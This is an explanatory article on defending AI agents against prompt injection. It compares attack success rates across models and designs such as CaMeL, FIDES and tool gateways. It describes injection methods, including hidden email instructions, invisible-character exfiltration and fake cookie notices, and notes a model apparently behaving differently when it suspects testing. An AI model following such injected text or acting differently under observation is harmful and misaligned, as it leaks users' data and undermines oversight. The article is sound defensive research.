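One of Anthropic's safeguards caused most of the weakness in coding. When a classifier that checks for cybersecurity misuse blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. That result may overstate how well Fable 5.1 resists attack, since the classifier probably diverted the attacks that looked most like hacking. Still, a safeguard against misuse by users seems to have made injection easier, and Anthropic says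 it is working on how its classifiers interact.

No setting is reliably safer than the others. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Against Shade, Fable 5.1 was far weaker in coding than in computer use. In the fixed test, however, its weakest setting was computer use, with an attack success rate of 4.1 per cent after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding.

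Less detail is available for some newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an email assistant, and it implies that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

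### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. If the success rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 1,000 emails for the same odds. Sending ten times as many emails is easy for a spammer, but it gives the defender more opportunities to notice the attack.

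Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent after one strong attack, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula for independent attempts predicts about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100, so it greatly overstates the attacker's success at 100 attempts.

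The main reason is probably that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If one task out of 100 fell to every attempt and the other 99 to none, the average success rate would be 1 per cent, but 100 attempts per task would still breach only one task. Fable 5.1's coding results show a milder version of this pattern. If the original attacker's 9.26 per cent success rate had applied equally to every scenario, all 40 would almost certainly have fallen within 200 attempts, but nine did not. Similar attempts also tend to fail together, because a model that ignores one wording will often ignore a slight variation on it.

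Attacks also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has better odds on later attempts, so a low success rate on the first attempt may not hold by the hundredth. Outcomes can also be linked across targets. Anthropic warns that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. If all those agents run the same model, the email may work on all of them or none.

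Repetition also explains why, in the table, the probes cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent but reduced the number of breached scenarios only from 38 to 36. The probes would protect most users against an attacker who gets one chance, but an attacker with 200 chances nearly always got in. Limiting attempts therefore helps a defender a lot, for example by blocking a sender after the first detected injection.

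### What the tests leave out

Most of the Claude figures exclude production safeguards, which makes the models look weaker than the products people use. Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test, always runs the injection probes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, and 3.7 per cent without it.

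The zeros in the September browser test came from attacks that Anthropic generated against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused on newer ones. The test therefore measures only whether auto mode stops attacks written for another target, and an attacker who studied auto mode might do better. Nasr and colleagues found their gap between claimed and actual protection in this kind of situation.

Fixed tests also change as Gray Swan adds attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0 per cent at release to 4.8 per cent in the September card because the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, not because the model had become weaker. Comparisons between companies are harder still, because Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

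Longer tasks may give an attacker more openings. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has an interest in finding such risks. It describes its test as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, which seems to conflict with the 2.5 per cent attack success rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

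Companies also choose which test results to publish. VentureBeat compared safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection results in four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, so readers cannot tell whether repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3 models.

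A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low attack success rate in tests could partly reflect caution that the model shows only when a scenario looks artificial.

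Finally, injection tests cover only cases where the user is honest and hasn't passed on the attack. Opus 5.5 did well on these tests but refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Its injection scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a case like the phishing exercise.

### Whether resistance belongs in the guarantee

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count the model's resistance to attack as part of the security guarantee. It argues that attackers have kept succeeding against language models without much extra effort, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. On this view, no test can make a security argument sound if it assumes the model will refuse.

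The evidence from 2026 supports the conclusion better than it supports the claim about effort. In one Anthropic browser test without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 per cent for Opus 5, so attackers now have to work harder in some settings. But results from the stronger version of Shade show that more effort can quickly undo such gains, and nobody can prove that a still stronger attacker won't appear.

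One argument for relying partly on the model is that fixed limits cannot prevent every bad decision. Li and colleagues, writing for Perplexity, describe an agent that buys from one supplier when another offers the same quality for less. If a hostile web page influenced the choice, a spending limit would not help, because it permits both purchases. Someone or something has to judge whether the purchase makes sense, and on most tasks that will be the model. Fixed limits also make agents less useful, as CaMeL's poor results in AgentDyn suggest. Li and colleagues regard every security mechanism as a trade-off between usability, function and risk.

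Lowering an attack's success rate helps even when it doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a hostile email reaches a million assistants. The attacker can expect 10,000 victims at a success rate of 1 per cent, and 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. The lower rate spares 9,000 people on average, although the attacker will still almost certainly succeed somewhere if the attempts are independent. A lower rate is less reassuring for a company protecting one valuable database, since a single success may be enough.

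The two sides partly agree. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences, and Li and colleagues want deterministic enforcement for high-consequence actions. OpenAI, which invests heavily in training models to resist attacks, has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Both sides would therefore require a fixed check before a large payment, and both would prefer a model that rarely proposes a fraudulent one.

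They differ over how much freedom an agent should gain as attack rates fall. The purchasing agent's spending limit caps the loss from one bad purchase. The model's resistance determines how often a hostile page causes such a purchase. If the model becomes ten times more resistant and the company then raises the limit tenfold, the expected loss could stay the same, but the worst single loss would be ten times larger.

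## Separating instructions from data and tracking information flow

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model to resist malicious instructions can limit what the agent may do once it has read untrusted text. The simplest way is to remove one of the abilities an attack needs. More elaborate designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions and track where that text goes.

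### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. If it could not communicate externally, the hostile email could not get the password resets to the attacker. Removing every outbound channel is harder than removing the send tool. For example, SpAIware leaked conversations through an image address, and the attack on Claude Code used ping.

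Meta turned this warning into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person might approve its actions, for example.

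The two rules differ mainly in the third property. Suppose the email assistant can read and delete mail but cannot communicate with anyone outside. It lacks one part of the trifecta, so an attacker cannot use it to send out stolen data. It still breaks the Rule of Two, because deleting mail changes state, and a hostile email might make it delete an invoice.

Both rules exclude a lot of useful work. An assistant that reads all incoming mail, looks up the answers in the inbox and replies by itself has the full trifecta. So does a coding agent that handles public bug reports, reads private code and posts comments. Meta considers three restrictions for an email agent much like the one in this example. The agent could read mail only from trustworthy senders, but then it couldn't summarise an enquiry from a new client. It could work without private data, for instance in a test environment, but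 then it couldn't help with the user's inbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The last option suits the offsite summary best.

Even mail to trusted recipients can do harm, because a hostile email might make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. Meta also admits that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not suit agents that run in the background well.

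### Six design patterns

The Rule of Two applies to a session as a whole, while *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) covers what happens within one. Its principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

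| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The developer has to foresee every action |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Hostile text can change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
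| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | The attacker can control what the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Hostile text can still change the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model processes the results | Hostile text in the results |

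Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because strangers' mail should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But they describe a case where a fixed plan gives little protection. The user asks the assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants, so the plan is to read the email, search the inbox and reply. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email can make the assistant look for extra secrets and encode them in the reply with invisible characters. The attack uses only steps that are in the plan, and the reply goes to the person the user chose.

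Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and has no tools. Its answers go into variables, and the privileged model receives only the variables' names, so it might instruct the system to display "email-summary-1" without receiving the text.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in this pattern, as Willison (2025) concedes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user might ask the agent to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but if an attacker has edited the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there without having seen any of the attacker's text.

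### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to close that gap. It keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan and records where each value came from.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program step by step. It stores tool results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
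3. When the program needs something from free text, such as an address in an email, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the format of the answer.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that show the value's source and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the inputs with the security policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

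The first three steps protect control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch that the privileged model didn't write. Steps 4 and 5 deal with the substituted address, using the interpreter's record that the address came from the notes.

CaMeL assumes the usual attacker, who controls content, and it trusts the user, the planning model and the tools. The planning model is therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB), though hostile emails can't reach it. CaMeL would not have stopped Anthropic's phishing exercise, because it trusts whatever the user's request contains.

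### The offsite summary with labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and restricts where it may go. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When a system combines data *x* and *y* into a new value *z*, the label of *z* is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join, written ⊔, is the most restrictive combination of the two labels. A value is trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

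Suppose the email assistant works this way and the user makes the original request, to summarise the decisions about Thursday's offsite and send them to Priya. The privileged model might write this program:

```
emails  = search_inbox("offsite")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the decisions", emails)
priya   = address_book("Priya")
send_email(to=priya, body=summary)
```

The search finds two emails between the user, Priya and a colleague called Tom. It also finds the stranger's "Offsite logistics" message, which contains the hidden instruction to forward the password resets. The system treats the text of all emails as untrusted.

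| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's address, from the address book | Trusted | The user |
| The colleagues' two emails | Untrusted | The user, Priya and Tom |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | The user and the stranger |
| The summary of all three | Untrusted | The user |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a sensible policy for tools that send data out. It permits a call if trusted data alone determined whether to send and to whom, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the content.

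The system allows the email to Priya. The summary's label alone would block it, because only the user may read all three emails. But the decision to send came from the user's request and the address came from the address book, so the policy treats the call as the user's deliberate choice to share. The hidden instruction reached only the quarantined model, which can neither search nor send.

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to whoever is organising the offsite. The program has to get the organiser's address from the emails. The stranger has written that the organiser uses a new outside address, and the quarantined model returns that address. It inherits the label "untrusted", so the call fails the first condition. The call also fails the second, because the stranger isn't allowed to read the summary. The interpreter blocks the call or asks the user about it.

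The same check can block a legitimate message. Even if the quarantined model correctly names Priya as the organiser, her address is still untrusted, and she is not on the summary's list of readers because the summary includes content from the stranger's email. Without that email, the readers would be the user, Priya and Tom, and the message would be sent. A stranger can therefore block legitimate work just by having an email turn up in the search.

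Labels also catch leaks when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers a backlog of email. One colleague has sent the user a preview of the quarterly sales, and another, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails is labelled as readable only by the user, so the agent can't send it by itself.

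### FIDES and its successor

CaMeL has to write its whole program in advance, but FIDES, developed at Microsoft, chooses one tool call at a time (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if reading the result would make the label of the planning model's context more restrictive.

Sometimes the planning model can't continue without knowing what a variable contains. It may open the variable, but the whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on. FIDES also lets the planning model ask a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the possible answers. For example, a user might ask the assistant to check the last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model asks the quarantined model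 whether there is a request and allows only yes or no as an answer. If it reads a yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. The policy can let the yes or no influence the next action because one bit of information is too little to hold an instruction, but an attacker can still cause a false yes.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES. The planning model in FIDES has no information about which actions the policy will block, so it triggers blocks it could have avoided. Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes the data trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But that one decision matters more, because the agent would also carry out an eleventh item that the user overlooked.

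### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, reports the most recent results for CaMeL. The researchers divided the AgentDojo benchmark's tasks among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 per cent when every agent used it.

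Most of that improvement came from older models. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 at zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every leading model they targeted. CaMeL's advantage on new models is that it protects the plan regardless of which attacks were tested.

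The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the way one agent passes requests to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent kept this text away from its own planning model, but pasted the summary into its request to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the outsider. An extended version of CaMeL passes data between agents separately from instructions, and no attack succeeded against it.

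CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. These tests used only the protected plan and no security policies, so a real deployment that also checked labels might block more. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark, since CaMeL completed no tasks in AgentDyn.

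Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. Hiding text in variables was not enough by itself, because the planning model could still open a variable and follow instructions it found there. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company labelling its own data doesn't know where attacks will come from. With the checks on, FIDES completed 59 per cent of office tasks and 52.5 per cent of banking tasks, compared with 75 and 98.8 per cent for the ordinary agent.

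Kolluri and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because few companies would let an undefended agent make payments by itself. The realistic alternative is an agent that keeps asking for permission. For each design, they counted the AgentDojo tasks finished without human approval and the total approvals needed across all completed tasks. The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

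| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Adds labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure the defence makes the agent more useful. The argument is persuasive for companies that require approvals, but less so for users who have turned them off. It also assumes that people approve legitimate actions and refuse malicious ones. On a second benchmark, which tested browser agents, attacks hijacked the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and website. They never hijacked Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's task in that benchmark was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

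These designs also use more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL with GPT-4o and found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that a task such as reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds, and that reusing old plans and reading structured data with ordinary code can halve the delay and token use. Costa and colleagues give no comparable figure for FIDES, but they acknowledge that its calls to the quarantined model add delay and tokens, and say they did not optimise for efficiency.

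### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

All these designs work best when the user's request determines the plan. With the project setup guide, the plan depends on what the guide says, and CaMeL can't write a program for steps it hasn't seen. FIDES can open the guide, but its policy will then block the installation. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues count FIDES's failures on them as the policy working as intended. That is the right result for security, but the user still has to do the task or approve it.

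A program can handle some surprises by including branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to predict what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page, and write a response to each possibility. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The defence improved the performance of some small open models by up to 19 per cent.

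### Lies, side channels and spreading labels

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step to find and dismiss cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker picks a path that is already in the plan. Labels don't help much, since a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, catches some of these attacks, but the researchers found ways around both.

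The email assistant has the same weakness. The stranger's message can't redirect the summary, but it can claim that the offsite has moved to Friday, and Priya may believe it. A stricter policy could require the body of the outgoing email to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail.

Information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose the user tells the assistant to write to a supplier only if the inbox contains a rival's offer. Even if the message doesn't mention the offer, the supplier learns that one exists by receiving it. FIDES tracks data that moves from one value to another, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls or when it calls them. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would in effect stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading secret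 data.

Labels tend to become more restrictive as a task goes on. In the FIDES experiments, adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent, without hiding data in variables, cut its completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3 to 20 per cent. One untrusted message made the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocked most useful actions. Variables delay this problem, but once the planning model opens an untrusted one, the policy restricts the rest of the task. Relaxing the labels brings back the risk of prompt injection. For example, a system could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but the security guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

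### Writing the policies

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted, who may read what and what each tool may accept. According to Willison, CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must write and maintain these policies, and that frequent approval requests tire them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments partly because any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary.

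According to Microsoft, adding a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to its labelling system requires a developer to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. Existing notes in a tool's description, such as whether it only reads data, can provide rough defaults. The labels may also be wrong. For example, FIDES assumes that only the sender and recipients of an email are allowed to read it, although any of them could have shared it more widely.

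### Use in products

Information flow control reached released software in 2026 as an experimental feature. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an optional part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to the announcement, most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a handwritten list of permitted actions.

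The toolkit treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them, so a single missing label can let hostile text through. Microsoft is asking developers whether "untrusted" would be a better default. That would be safer, but it would also worsen the spread of restrictive labels.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub on a version for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch it on, and it does not yet cover all tools or other companies' MCP servers. GitHub's own MCP server can label the content it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public repository, and as trusted and private if it comes from a private one. If the agent has read both kinds, the policy stops it from posting publicly. This applies the lethal trifecta to individual actions, so an agent that has read only public material can still post a comment. However, the labels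 are crude, and hostile text that an employee copies into a private repository would count as trusted.

Microsoft says GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents automatically on a repository, use similar labels. So by mid-2026 at least one large company was offering these designs to customers, mostly as opt-in features. It is unclear whether any mainstream assistant had them on by default by December.

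## Where to enforce limits on an agent's actions

Any rule about an agent's actions, with or without information-flow labels, has to be checked somewhere in the system. Suppose a company wants its email assistant to send each invoice only to the customer who owes the money. Every file and network connection the assistant uses goes through the operating system, so a check there is hard to bypass. But the operating system has no record of which files are invoices or who the customers are. A check on the assistant's tool calls can use that information, but it doesn't help if the assistant finds another way to send mail.

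Security researchers call this problem the semantic gap, because people express policies in different terms from the ones a system can enforce. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this is why rules about a browsing agent's clicks work badly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that ordinary computers narrow the gap with layers. The operating system controls which folders a browser can write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a plain-language request directly into tool calls, with no layers in between where a suitable check could go.

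### One invoice, four places to check it

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send invoice 1042 to a customer, the Harbour Café. The assistant reads the invoice from a folder, finds the café's address in the customer records and sends a message through an online mail service. The company could check this action in the operating system, on the network, in a web proxy or in a tool gateway. A web proxy relays web requests, and in this example it can also decrypt them. A tool gateway relays calls between the agent and its tools.

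| Place | Information available | A possible rule | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A process opens a file, then a network connection | Read only the invoices folder, and start no other programs | The wrong invoice from the right folder |
| Network | An encrypted connection to the mail service | Connect only to the mail service | A message to a stranger through the same service |
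| Web proxy | A request to send a message, with its recipient and attachment | Send only to addresses on the customer list | One customer's invoice sent to another customer |
| Tool gateway | A call to a "send invoice" tool, with a customer and an invoice number | The invoice must belong to that customer | Mail sent without using the tool |

The rules lower in the table are closer to what the company wants, but they depend on more assumptions. The proxy has to recognise the mail service's request format, which may change without notice. The gateway needs a tool whose inputs name the customer and the invoice. If the assistant has only a general command-line tool, the gateway receives a line of code and has to work out what the code will do. None of the four rules would catch an invoice whose bank details an attacker had changed.

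A gateway can also take earlier actions into account. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions before they run, gives the example of an agent that retrieves all the customer records and emails them to an outside partner. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps leak personal data. The specification's sample policy blocks email to outside addresses once the agent has read personal data. That policy would stop the leak, but it could also block the café's invoice, because the assistant must look up a customer before emailing them. The company would need a narrower rule that lets customers receive their own data.

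### The agent as an operating system

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares an agent to a whole computer. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, whom an attacker might persuade to do anything. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests a program can make to the kernel, such as for a file or a network connection. The agent's runtime, roughly its harness, corresponds to the kernel and has to enforce the rules whatever the model requests.

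Comparing agents with operating systems helps to identify missing protections. An operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but an agent puts the results of every tool into the same context. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs, but they found no agent that did this.

The researchers tested four open-source agents of the kind OpenClaw made popular. These agents run on the user's machine, connect to email and other accounts, and can install add-ons called skills. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted network access. The researchers tried 16 attacks, using either a malicious skill or messages from someone who could chat with the agent. They used a monitor in the operating system's kernel to help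 determine whether each attack had reached its goal, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Attacks that applied | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 16 | 11 |
| IronClaw | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | 15 | 7 |

The protections these projects advertise often failed. OpenClaw has a formal threat model and some policy enforcement, yet every attack succeeded against it. Its security audit looked for a command that runs text as code, but missed the command if the opening parenthesis was on the next line. IronClaw limits its sandboxed tools to approved web addresses, but the researchers still got the agent to fetch an arbitrary page. IronClaw's total looks better than it is because four of the attacks involved features it lacks. Nanobot resisted a larger share of the attacks that applied to it than IronClaw did.

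Sandboxing worked fairly well where developers applied it thoroughly. NemoClaw blocked four of the five attacks on the host system and was the only agent to block the arbitrary web page. But all four agents revealed one user's secret to another and sent unsolicited messages to outsiders. A sandbox around the whole agent protects the computer it runs on but does little to separate two people who share the agent.

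The main tests used an open model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 for OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 for IronClaw. They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this better than the OpenClaw results do. However, the researchers did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the new model, which a determined attacker would do.

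### The agent as a device on a network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents the way company networks already treat computers that administrators don't fully trust. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that all its requests and messages must pass through. The sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive details from it, refuse it or ask the user. A central control plane, which the agents cannot reach, sends the rules to the sidecars. By default, an agent may not send data to anyone, but each task comes with narrow permissions that name a destination, a type of data and a purpose.

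Tran and colleagues accept that rules about connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from telling an approved service too much. For example, an agent should not include a medical detail meant for a health app in a restaurant booking. To handle these cases, they use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it is shared.

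The sidecar applies fixed rules to clear cases and passes the rest to a "semantic engine", which bases its decisions on the user's intent and the agent's recent actions. In the invoice example, a fixed rule could allow the connection to the mail service, and the engine would decide whether the café should receive this document. The control plane sets which AI models the engine may use, so some of these decisions would again be probabilistic. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context that the agent supplies to the engine. They present a reference design without any tests, so it is not yet known how often the engine would make mistakes.

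Despite the networking terminology, the sidecar also intercepts tool calls, memory operations and file access. It would need much the same information as a tool gateway.

### Browser agents and HTTP requests

The semantic gap is widest for an agent that operates a browser, because its tools are clicks and keystrokes. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried blocking such an agent from going directly to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. There are too many routes to any page for a developer to list and block them all.

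Their solution is to check HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website. Different sequences of clicks can place the same Amazon order, but the browser still has to send Amazon a request to place it. The system, an extension for Chrome, works in three steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to named actions, such as viewing the cart or placing an order. They or another trusted party write policies for those actions.
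2. A language model picks the policies that the user's task needs, for example permission to place an order of up to $50. It receives only the task and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page cannot influence it. The user then confirms the choice.
3. The extension checks every request against the chosen policies while the agent works.

Even a simple spending limit takes some care to enforce. An agent with a $50 limit could place two $49 orders, so the extension can also count orders. Sometimes the total appears only on the page, not in the request, so the extension has to read it before the page closes.

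Meng and colleagues tested the second step on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Each of three models chose exactly the right policies for at least 94 per cent of the tasks in every category. In one error, the user wanted a sofa under $300 on a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for the shopping cart.

To test the checks themselves, they assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on the software site GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key, and the extension blocked all 12. This is a stronger test than waiting for a model to fall for an injection, but it covered only one site and two user tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. Every attack also needed an action that the policy prohibited, whereas an agent with permission to comment could still post something harmful. Loading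 a series of GitLab pages took 7.25 per cent longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15 per cent longer with 300, which is small compared with the time a model takes to choose each action.

The approach depends heavily on website developers. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 of the site's functions, and developers would have to update such a map whenever the site changed. If a map is incomplete, the user has only the protection they had before. The extension also does not check WebSockets, a separate type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

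### Tool gateways and the hope for MCP

Agents with specific tools, such as "send invoice", don't need a sitemap, because the tool call already describes the action. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each agent framework had its own format for tools. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that with MCP every call uses the same method regardless of framework, so it seemed that a single gateway could check them all.

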